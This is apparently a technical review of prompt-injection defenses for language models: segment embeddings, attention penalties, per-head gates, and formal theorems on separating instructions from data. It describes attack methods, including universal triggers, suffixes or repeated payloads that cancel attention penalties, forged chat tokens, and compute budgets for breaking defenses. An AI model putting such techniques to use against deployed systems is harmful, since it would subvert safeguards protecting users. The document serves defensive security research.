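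Some of the damage appeared even when the prompt contained no data to mark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ASIDE matched the original model when the prompt contained only the question. With five worked examples before the question, it scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the original. ASIDE rotated none of this text because all of it was trusted, so the loss must have come from the fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on short, single-turn examples taught it habits that fit only that format.

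They describe their defense as more robust than ASIDE to adaptive attacks, but their main results for those attacks give rates only for the undefended models, SecAlign's method and their own. ASIDE's results on the agent benchmarks can't show how robust it is either, because a model that can't call tools will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

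## Origin labels and attention gates: the 2026 designs and their adaptive tests

ISE, ASIDE and AIR change the vectors of untrusted tokens but don't directly limit how much attention those tokens get. Two designs from the autumn of 2026 use the origin label to set such limits. In September, Yuxuan Zhang, Jeff Huang and Guofei Gu introduced Provenance-Aware Transformers in *Origin Is All You Need*. Their design applies the same penalty in every attention head. Heads of Security, which Shilov and colleagues released in October, learns separate settings for each head.

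Both teams report that optimized attacks did much worse against their designs. It is unclear whether the attacks on the first design were optimized on the defended model. The second held up well against a black-box attacker, but a white-box attack with enough computing power broke it in 90 of 100 cases on one benchmark.

### One penalty for every head

In a Provenance-Aware Transformer, the application assigns each token to one of four "rings". Ring 0 is the system prompt, ring 1 the model's own output, ring 2 the user's input and other trusted content, and ring 3 untrusted content. As in ISE, the model adds a learned vector for the ring to the token's embedding. The new part is a table $B$ with one number for each pair of rings. When token $i$ attends to token $j$, the model adds the number for their rings, $r_i$ and $r_j$, to the usual attention score, $s_{ij}$:

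$$\text{score}_{ij} = s_{ij} + B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The usual score measures how well token $j$'s key matches token $i$'s query. When training on injections starts, the table contains a large penalty, $-\delta$, wherever the model's output or the user's text attends to ring 3, and zeros elsewhere. Training then adjusts the table, which all layers and heads share.

The model exponentiates the scores and then scales the resulting weights to add up to 1, so the penalty multiplies an untrusted token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before scaling. If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the developer's question and the sales email, setting $\delta = 5$ reduces the email's share from 50% to about 0.7%. The paper gives neither $\delta$ nor the trained values, so the real penalty could be much larger or smaller.

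Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content as much as injections. A model that barely attends to an email, for example, will struggle to say whether it is a sales pitch. They suggest dividing external documents into trusted and untrusted rings. Their training data avoids the problem because they insert each attack into ring 2 text and label only the attack as ring 3. A real application could label text this way only if it knew which sentence of the email was the attack, in which case it could delete that sentence.

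Their usefulness test doesn't address the problem either, because AlpacaEval's prompts contain no untrusted documents. The defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.8% of comparisons with the undefended model, so it can still follow ordinary instructions, but the test didn't measure whether it can summarize a web page labelled ring 3.

### What the penalty contributes

The paper compares the full design with a model fine-tuned on the same kind of injection data but without rings, and with a finished model whose attention penalty is set to zero. The table gives success rates for fixed attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training data follows the pattern of SEP, and the other three test sets were not used in training.

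| Model | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned without rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Full design | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Full design, penalty removed afterwards | 72.0% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Fine-tuning without rings stopped most of these attacks. The rings made a larger difference on Mistral-7B, where they cut the success rate on PI-Attack from 17.77% to 0.03%. This is good evidence that the design helps against unfamiliar fixed attacks when the application labels the injection correctly.

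Removing the penalty made the Llama model far easier to attack than the undefended one. Zhang, Huang and Gu conclude that the penalty is the main source of protection, and the finished model does depend on it. But the penalty also hid the injections from the model during training, so the rest of the weights got little training in resisting them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the ring vectors would work in a model trained without the penalty. The result also suggests that an application that mislabels an attacker's text as trusted could be less secure than one with no defense, though the paper doesn't test this.

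The first of two training stages uses about 105,000 ordinary examples to teach the model to work with rings, and the second adds injections. Skipping the first stage barely changed the attack success rates, but it reduced the Llama model's win rate from 48.8% to 28.7%.

### Universal triggers and triggers made for one prompt

The paper's two optimized attacks each search for text that works across many prompts. Yang and colleagues call such text universal, while a prompt-specific suffix is one the attacker optimizes for a single known input. Universal text is often the more realistic threat, because someone who plants an injection in a web page doesn't know what the reader will ask their assistant to do.

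One attack is GCG with a universal suffix. The other comes from Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, who separate the payload from the "execution trigger", the text that makes the model carry it out. Their trigger has a part before the payload and a part after it. Ideally, for every payload $\alpha$ and every application prompt $\Sigma$, the model $G$ would respond to the payload inside the trigger $\Upsilon$ as though the payload were its entire input:

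$$G\big(\Sigma(\Upsilon(\alpha))\big) \equiv G(\alpha)$$

The attacker optimizes the trigger once and can then insert a new payload without searching again. The search needs white-box access to a model but no knowledge of the application's task. Pasquini and colleagues reported success rates of about 95% on Llama-3, and found that the search used chat-format tags, parentheses and code-comment symbols. These include some of the same imitation tricks that people use, although nobody had written them into the search.

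After 2,000 optimization steps per attack, GCG succeeded in 50.71% of cases on undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.44% on the provenance-aware version. Neural Exec's success rate fell from 47.81% to 0.87% according to the paper's text, but from 48.44% to 1.56% according to its table, a discrepancy that doesn't change the overall result.

The attacks seem to have been fairly weak, judging by their success rates on the undefended model. Prompt-specific GCG succeeded in 84% of cases on the same undefended model in SecAlign's original tests, and Neural Exec reached only about half the success rate that its inventors reported on Llama-3. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. A universal string is also harder to find than a separate string for each prompt, because it has to work on many prompts at once. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that no prompt-specific strings exist,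 and *Origin Is All You Need* does not include a prompt-specific search.

Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker with a universal trigger, because the same trigger can be placed in many documents without extra work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 1.44\%$, an attacker who reaches 100 users has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

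### Transfer or adaptive?

In a transfer test, the attacker optimizes text on a different model and then tries it on the defended one. Zhang, Huang and Gu call their attacks adaptive and say that the attacker has the target's weights and gradients. But they say only that they optimized and evaluated the attacks on "LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct", a name they use both for the undefended model and for the family of defended versions built from it. They don't say that they ran a new search for each version, and they show no loss curves from the defended model.

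The paper claims an adaptive test but doesn't establish that it ran one. GCG succeeded in only 3.19% of cases against the model fine-tuned without rings, which has no special architecture. When Pandya and colleagues ran prompt-specific GCG directly on the StruQ version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it succeeded in 57.5% of cases. The 3.19% could come from transferring a suffix made for the undefended model to the fine-tuned one, or from a weak universal search on the fine-tuned model.

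A transfer test, which reuses attacks trained against another model, can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections, to train an attacker against undefended Llama-3.3-70B. It succeeded 99% of the time on that model but only 4% of the time on Meta SecAlign. When they trained an attacker against Meta SecAlign itself, it succeeded 82% of the time.

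A successful transfer attack is strong evidence of a weakness in the target model, because the attacker didn't need its gradients. Yang and colleagues found that universal suffixes optimized on a surrogate model also worked against a separately released model trained with the newer version of SecAlign.

### Does a fixed label remove the gradient?

Zhang, Huang and Gu attribute the low success rates to the attacker having "no gradient signal" that could change a token's ring. But the attacker doesn't have to change the ring, because the attacker's words still affect the attention score.

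Treat the email as a single token with score $s$ before the penalty, and let $T$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of everything else. The email's share of the attention is

$$w = \frac{e^{s-\delta}}{e^{s-\delta} + T}, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial s} = w(1-w)$$

The attacker can cancel the penalty by finding words that raise $s$ by $\delta$. The derivative is small when $w$ is small, but it is never zero. In the example with $\delta = 5$, it falls from 0.25 to about 0.0066, which is nearly 40 times smaller. But GCG uses gradients only to rank possible swaps, and shrinking all the estimates by the same factor wouldn't change their order.

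A real model has many heads and layers, so the penalty won't shrink every part of the gradient equally. If $\delta$ is large enough, rounding errors could hide the gradient, or no available words might raise the score enough. The defense would then be very strong, but the model would also barely be able to use the content of ring 3. An attack such as ASTRA, which searches for tokens that draw attention to the payload, would be a natural way to test where the limit lies, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

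### A gate for each head

Heads of Security uses three channels: trusted text, untrusted text and the chat template's own tokens. Each head has a small table of learned numbers $g$, one for each pair of channels. The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a gate between 0 and 1, and the gate multiplies the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1:

$$\text{weight}_{ij} \propto \sigma\big(g_{c_i,c_j}\big)\, e^{s_{ij}}$$

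Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the channels of the two tokens, and $s_{ij}$ is again the usual attention score.

If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the question and the email, a gate that keeps a tenth of the email's weight cuts the email's share from 50% to about 9%. Another head can leave its gate open and attend to the email as usual. The idea is that some heads help the model follow instructions while others help it read, so training can close the gates in the first group and leave them open in the second.

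Shilov and colleagues tested whether the separate gates matter by replacing them in gpt-oss-20b with one fixed gate shared by all heads. When the shared gate cut untrusted text to about a tenth of its usual weight, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time, but the model completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the model completed 59.6% of its tasks. When the shared gate cut the weight to about 4%, the model completed 22.6% of the tasks. This supports the concern about the shared penalty in Provenance-Aware Transformers, although that design also trains the rest of the model, which could learn to compensate.

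Most of the learned gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it. These seem to help the model notice attacks. With only those gates active, gpt-oss-20b flagged 28.2% of injected emails, compared with 11.0% for the original model. With all gates active it flagged only 3.1%, so the defended model may ignore an attack without warning the user.

The team also ran the role probes that Ye and colleagues had proposed for defended models. With the gates, the probes recognized tool output more accurately and were less likely to classify injected text as coming from the user. The gates change the model's activations according to the channel, so the probes may partly be detecting the label itself. The experiment used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so it doesn't show whether an optimized injection could restore the confusion between injected text and user text.

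### The same data, fewer trainable parts

Shilov and colleagues trained Heads of Security with SecAlign's preference method and preference data, so that differences in the results would come mainly from which parameters each method trains. On Llama-3.3-70B, Heads of Security trains 46,080 parameters and SecAlign trains 349 million. They used the released Meta SecAlign model for the Llama comparison and trained their own SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b.

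Heads of Security, the smaller change, lowered scores on MMLU-Pro much less than SecAlign did. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 56.3% without a defense, 54.8% with Heads of Security and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. All of this text was trusted, so the effect of SecAlign's training extended beyond the data channel. Heads of Security did worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. It completed 18.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for the undefended model and 41.7% for SecAlign.

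The RL-Hammer tests used 310 InjecAgent cases for training and 100 others for evaluation. Each attacker trained for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, or about 99,000 attempts. The table gives the highest success rate that any attacker reached against each model, including attackers trained on other models.

| Target and reasoning effort | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
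| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The improvement over SecAlign is large in every row. But the attacker trained on Heads of Security succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts at medium effort and in none on Llama, so it had very little to learn from. In both cases, an attacker trained on SecAlign did better against Heads of Security than the one trained on Heads of Security. The 10% and 1% may therefore partly reflect a failure to train the attacker.

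The result at low reasoning effort supports this, since the attacker succeeded in 40% of its training attempts and then broke 36% of the test cases. More reasoning also seems to protect the model, as the same attacker succeeded only 4% of the time when the target used medium effort.

### Claudini: an agent that rewrites the search

For their white-box test, Shilov and colleagues used the method from *Claudini* (2026), in which a coding agent develops the attack algorithm. The agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It then repeats a loop:

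1. Read the code and results of earlier attempts.
2. Write a new search algorithm or change an existing one.
3. Run it with a fixed amount of computing.
4. Use the result to plan the next version.

The agent searches for attack algorithms instead of writing injections itself. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for algorithms that could force three small models to produce random ten-token strings. Most of the improvement came from combining known methods and tuning their settings. The agent's best algorithm starts with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, adjusts the weights by gradient, and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token, whereas GCG swaps whole tokens throughout.

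*Claudini* then ran the finished algorithms on Meta SecAlign, using 50 AlpacaFarm tasks, a 20-token suffix and a payload that asks for one fixed word. On the 70B model, the best algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning. On the 8B model, the highest rate was 92%. GCG's rates in the designers' own tests had been 47.1% and 20.7%. The algorithms were developed on other models, but they optimized each suffix on Meta SecAlign itself, so these were direct white-box attacks, not transfer attacks. *Claudini* argues that a new defense should at minimum survive this kind of automated search.

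Five of the six researchers behind *Claudini* also worked on Heads of Security, so the people testing the defense knew both the attack and the defense well but were not independent. They had another agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, adapt the search to the defended gpt-oss-20b over 50 rounds, using six AgentDojo cases. The version they chose, V38, made the model carry out the attacker's action in three of the six cases. An earlier version had reached a lower loss but succeeded in none, so the usual GCG objective did not reliably predict success.

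V38 optimized a separate 120-token suffix for each of 200 new cases, with a budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per case. The table shows how much of that budget it needed to break half the cases.

| Benchmark | Undefended and SecAlign | Heads of Security | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 100 cases | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6–2.7 times |
| InjecAgent, 100 cases | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2–3.6 times |

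With the full budget, V38 broke 90% of the InjecAgent cases against Heads of Security, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. These figures count a case as broken if any suffix found during the search worked. If only the suffix the search returns counts, the rate against Heads of Security is 84%. An H100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak speed could do $10^{17}$ operations in about four minutes, so a threefold increase in compute is a modest obstacle for an attacker who has the weights and the full prompt.

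The unadapted search that V38 was developed from had succeeded in only 2% of the same InjecAgent cases against Heads of Security, so testing with that search alone would have made the defense look nearly unbreakable. Some of V38's improvement came from being a stronger attack overall, because the success rate on the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%.

The large lead that Heads of Security had over Meta SecAlign under RL-Hammer didn't appear in the white-box test on Llama-3.3-70B. With 50 times the budget, V38 broke 12 of 20 AgentDojo cases on the undefended model, 6 on Meta SecAlign and 7 on Heads of Security, though 20 cases are too few to rank the two defenses. Shilov and colleagues claim only that their design is harder to attack than the alternatives they tested, and say a motivated and capable attacker may still succeed.

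## Can marking guarantee separation?

Strong searches for attacks have broken many models that mark data, but this doesn't prove that every future design will fail. In older software, separating commands from data ended whole classes of attack, and designers of marking defenses hope to do the same. Zhang, Huang and Gu claim in *Origin Is All You Need* that their attention penalty provides an architectural guarantee. A theorem from June 2026 appears to rule out such a guarantee for ordinary language models, but its proof supports only a weaker conclusion.

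### The case from prepared statements

Chen and colleagues describe prompt injection as one of many attacks on systems that send commands and data over the same channel. Early telephone switches treated a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line as a hang-up. A hacker known as Captain Crunch discovered that he could call for free by playing this tone into the handset, and a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce it. The fraud ended when the telephone system moved its signals to a separate channel, which no sound from a caller could reach.

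SQL injection exploited the same weakness. If a website looks up customers by name, a visitor could type a quotation mark followed by a second command, and the database might run that command too. With a parameterised query, or prepared statement, the database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text, so it treats the text only as a name to search for. David C notes that this works whatever the visitor types.

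Chen and colleagues call the old database interface "unsafe-by-design" and the new one "safe-by-design", and they intend StruQ's two inputs to be safe by design too. This claim covers the interface but not the model behind it. They require that the model never follow an instruction in the data, but they present training such a model as a research problem and concede that StruQ is not completely secure in the worst case.

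The comparison holds for forgery. A caller can't fake a signal by whistling if the signaling channel carries no sound, and an email can't contain a reserved token if the application filters it out. But the software that runs the model has to enforce this. Zhan and colleagues typed six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving open models. In both places, all six reached the model as genuine reserved tokens.

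The comparison fails once the data has arrived safely in its own channel. A database only has to match the customer's name against its records, but a language model has to understand the email to decide whether it is a sales pitch. The model uses the same layers to read the email and choose its answer. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) argues that no equivalent of prepared statements exists for natural language, because the ability to follow instructions in text makes models useful and also vulnerable. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable.

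A guarantee also needs a definition of what it forbids. The model in the email example must answer yes to some emails and no to others, so some emails, such as an honest note about lunch, will always produce "no". The email has to be able to affect the answer through the facts it contains, but not by giving orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition of this separation among the open research questions, and leaves open whether separation is attainable. Zhang, Huang and Gu require that untrusted text have no "instruction-level" influence on the output, but they don't define which influences count as instruction-level.

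### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar ask whether a model's decisions can change when the data is reworded but keeps the same meaning. This lets them avoid defining an instruction.

Their model reads a trusted text $s$ followed by an untrusted text $u$, and assigns a probability to each possible action. Some actions are control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. Let $C(s,u)$ be the probabilities of these decisions. The model has "semantic-faithful control" if, for every trusted text and every pair of untrusted texts,

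$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

The symbol $\equiv$ means the two texts have the same meaning for the task. An email and a copy with a meaningless string at the end would count as equivalent. If a GCG suffix turns a refusal into a tool call, the model doesn't have semantic-faithful control.

The proof combines three results:

1. The model can't always tell where a piece of text came from. Let $P$ be the distribution of internal vectors for trusted text and $Q$ the distribution for untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Since the word "answer" has the same embedding in both channels, they do overlap, and the error rate is above zero.
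2. Untrusted text reaches the part of the model that makes the decision, because attention gives it some weight.
3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while the number of wordings with the same meaning is infinite or at least enormous. Correct behavior on the first group therefore doesn't prove correct behavior on the rest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar conclude that no mechanism operating only within the shared representation can guarantee semantic-faithful control on every input.

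They measured some of the overlap in the first step by comparing leaked system prompts with 50,000 user messages. With Mistral-7B's tokenizer, the two token frequency distributions overlapped by 0.547. By the formula, the best guess about whether a single token, seen without its context, came from a system prompt or a user message would be wrong about 27% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the distributions overlap, but they might no longer do so deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text. To support the assumption, Pant, Lohani and Kumar measured the distance between system prompts and user messages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It rose from 0.61 at layer 0 to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But a moderate distance doesn't prove that two distributions overlap. System prompts and user messages also differ in topic and style, so the measurement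 doesn't cleanly test whether the model can identify the source of a text.

### From "not guaranteed" to "impossible"

The main weakness is in the last step of the proof. Suppose a model learns in training to treat 1,000 wordings of the same sales pitch alike. The third result is correct that this doesn't prove the model will treat the next wording the same way. But the proof's conclusion, that the model *does* treat some wording differently, doesn't follow.

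A model that refuses every request is a simple counterexample. The email can pass through all its layers, and its training can be finite, yet its decision never depends on the email's wording. Pant, Lohani and Kumar make two further assumptions that exclude such models, but they say the main theorem doesn't need them.

A separate result based on these assumptions is that almost any change to the relevant internal vectors changes the decision probabilities. "Almost any" refers to a continuous space of possible changes, but text can produce only isolated points in that space. The result could therefore be true and still fail for every text an attacker can type.

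The proof does support the narrower conclusion that correct behavior on training examples can't by itself prove that a model will behave correctly on every input. In their discussion, Pant, Lohani and Kumar describe the theorem in roughly these terms, as a limit on guarantees and not a claim that all defenses are futile. In their introduction, they make the much stronger claim that perfect prevention is "mathematically impossible".

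Semantic-faithful control is also a poor measure of resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeys every order in every email, however the sender words it, satisfies the definition but is defenseless. A model that calls the attacker's tool once in a million attempts with one wording and twice in a million with another violates the definition, even though it could be very hard to attack.

There appears to be no published reply to the theorem yet.

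### Segment embeddings and origin labels

Whether the theorem applies depends on the kind of mark a defense uses. It applies to StruQ and SecAlign because they mark only the boundaries and give ordinary words the same embedding in both channels.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar dismiss "soft segment markers" as forgeable, but their examples are all typed tags and special tokens. ISE's segment vectors are not tokens, so an attacker can't forge them by typing. Pant et al. exempt designs with a tag that users can't write, that survives through every layer and that attention can't alter. They name ASIDE as an early example.

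ISE and ASIDE break the first step of the proof at the model's input, because they give the two channels different embeddings. But neither guarantees that the mark survives through the later layers, since both apply it only once. AIR's repeated vectors and the attention penalty in Provenance-Aware Transformers come closer to the exemption, because both apply the mark again at every layer.

The other two steps still apply to all these designs. The email still reaches the decision, and training covers only some of the possible emails. The output is a function $F(u, r)$ of the text $u$ and the labels $r$. The application can fix $r$ completely, but the attacker still chooses $u$, and the model has to respond to $u$ to do its job. In the ASIDE tests, ISE models followed nearly every fake completion even though their input was perfectly labeled.

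The exemption for ASIDE is therefore too generous. ASIDE guarantees that instructions and data enter the model as different vectors, but the model still has to learn from examples how to treat the two differently.

### Soft penalties and hard masks

An attention penalty limits how much the model attends to untrusted text, but the attacker can cancel it. Suppose one attention head divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the attacker's payload. If each is a single token and both have the same score, each gets 50% of the attention.

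Now add a label that subtracts 4 from the payload's score. Its share becomes

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{1 + e^{-4}} \approx \frac{0.018}{1.018} \approx 1.8\%$$

If the attacker finds a suffix that raises the payload's score by 4, the penalty cancels out and the payload's share returns to 50%, even though the label hasn't changed. If the suffix raises the score by 6, its share rises to 88%.

The attacker may not need a higher score. Since $e^{4}$ is about 55, repeating the payload 55 times gets the copies about as much total attention as the single instruction, even with the penalty in place. A fixed penalty per token therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a long email.

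A designer could choose a larger penalty. Models of this kind normalize their internal vectors before computing attention scores, so no text can push the scores above a certain limit. A penalty far above that limit would withstand every suffix of realistic length, but the model could then hardly read an ordinary email.

The extreme case is a hard mask, which adds minus infinity to the payload's attention score. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the payload gets no attention, and no finite increase in the score can change that. Shilov and colleagues point out that language models already use this method to stop each token from attending to later ones. The gates that Shilov and colleagues use always stay above zero, so they are soft penalties.

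A hard mask that blocks every route from the email to the answer guarantees separation. The output is the same for every email, so no injection can change it. But the model also can't do the task, because it must give the same answer to a sales pitch and a note about lunch.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar list hard masks among the designs their theorem does not cover, but they also observe that a model with no attention to untrusted text would be useless. Both statements are correct, so a complete mask is unlikely to suit an application that has to read the data.

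Chen and colleagues suggested blocking attention between the instruction and the data in the first layers only, which might lead the model to treat the two differently. But the later layers would still have to let the data affect the answer, and an attacker could search for text that exploits those layers.

### Existence and difficulty

Even if a proof that perfect prevention is impossible were sound, attacks could still be hard to find. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key can be opened with that key, but nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. Successful injections against a marked model could likewise exist but take too much computation to find.

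Pant, Lohani and Kumar include the attacker's computing budget in one formula, which bounds how well a classifier can tell trusted text from text that an attacker has chosen. They expect telling the two apart to get harder as the budget grows, but describe this as an empirical expectation that they have not proved. The formula gives no estimate of the budget an attack would need.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can easily use an optimizer to find inputs where the separation fails. The difficulty depends on the defense, but the argument has mostly held for designs that researchers have attacked with white-box access. Heads of Security raised the computing needed to break half the test cases only about threefold. A defense that raised it a billionfold would still not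 guarantee separation, but few attackers would have enough computing to break it.

### Formal results about filters and tools

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which are defenses outside the model that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that a continuous wrapper, one that gives similar prompts similar rewrites, can't both leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe.

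To see why, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, where each prompt's position is also its danger score and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. Because its output can't jump suddenly, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, which isn't safe. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond this point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting.

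Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover training or changes to the model's architecture, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee from marking. It also doesn't cover hard blocklists, which StruQ's filter resembles because the filter's output changes abruptly when a delimiter appears. Their separate result for finite sets of prompts shows that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn some unsafe prompt into the same text as a safe one. StruQ's filter does this whenever it deletes a forged delimiter, usually with no harm to the user.

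*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that restricting an agent's tools can protect it against some prompt injections. Once the agent reads untrusted text, it permanently loses access to any tool that an injection could misuse. The theorem defines a violation as any injected leak that a reference agent couldn't reproduce. For injections that make a single tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance, the protection holds no matter how the model behaves. David C recommends a similar rule, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges.

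A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, verified this theorem and the main results of *The Defense Trilemma*. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it can't show that the definitions describe real attacks. The tool guarantee does not cover a model whose obedience depends on a secret, a tool whose reply depends on the call, or an untrusted planner.

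The restriction also blocks some legitimate tasks. An assistant that loses its sending tool after opening an email can't send the reply its user asked for. And because the guarantee covers only tools and leaks, text in the email could still cause the assistant to wrongly answer "no" when asked whether the email is a sales pitch.
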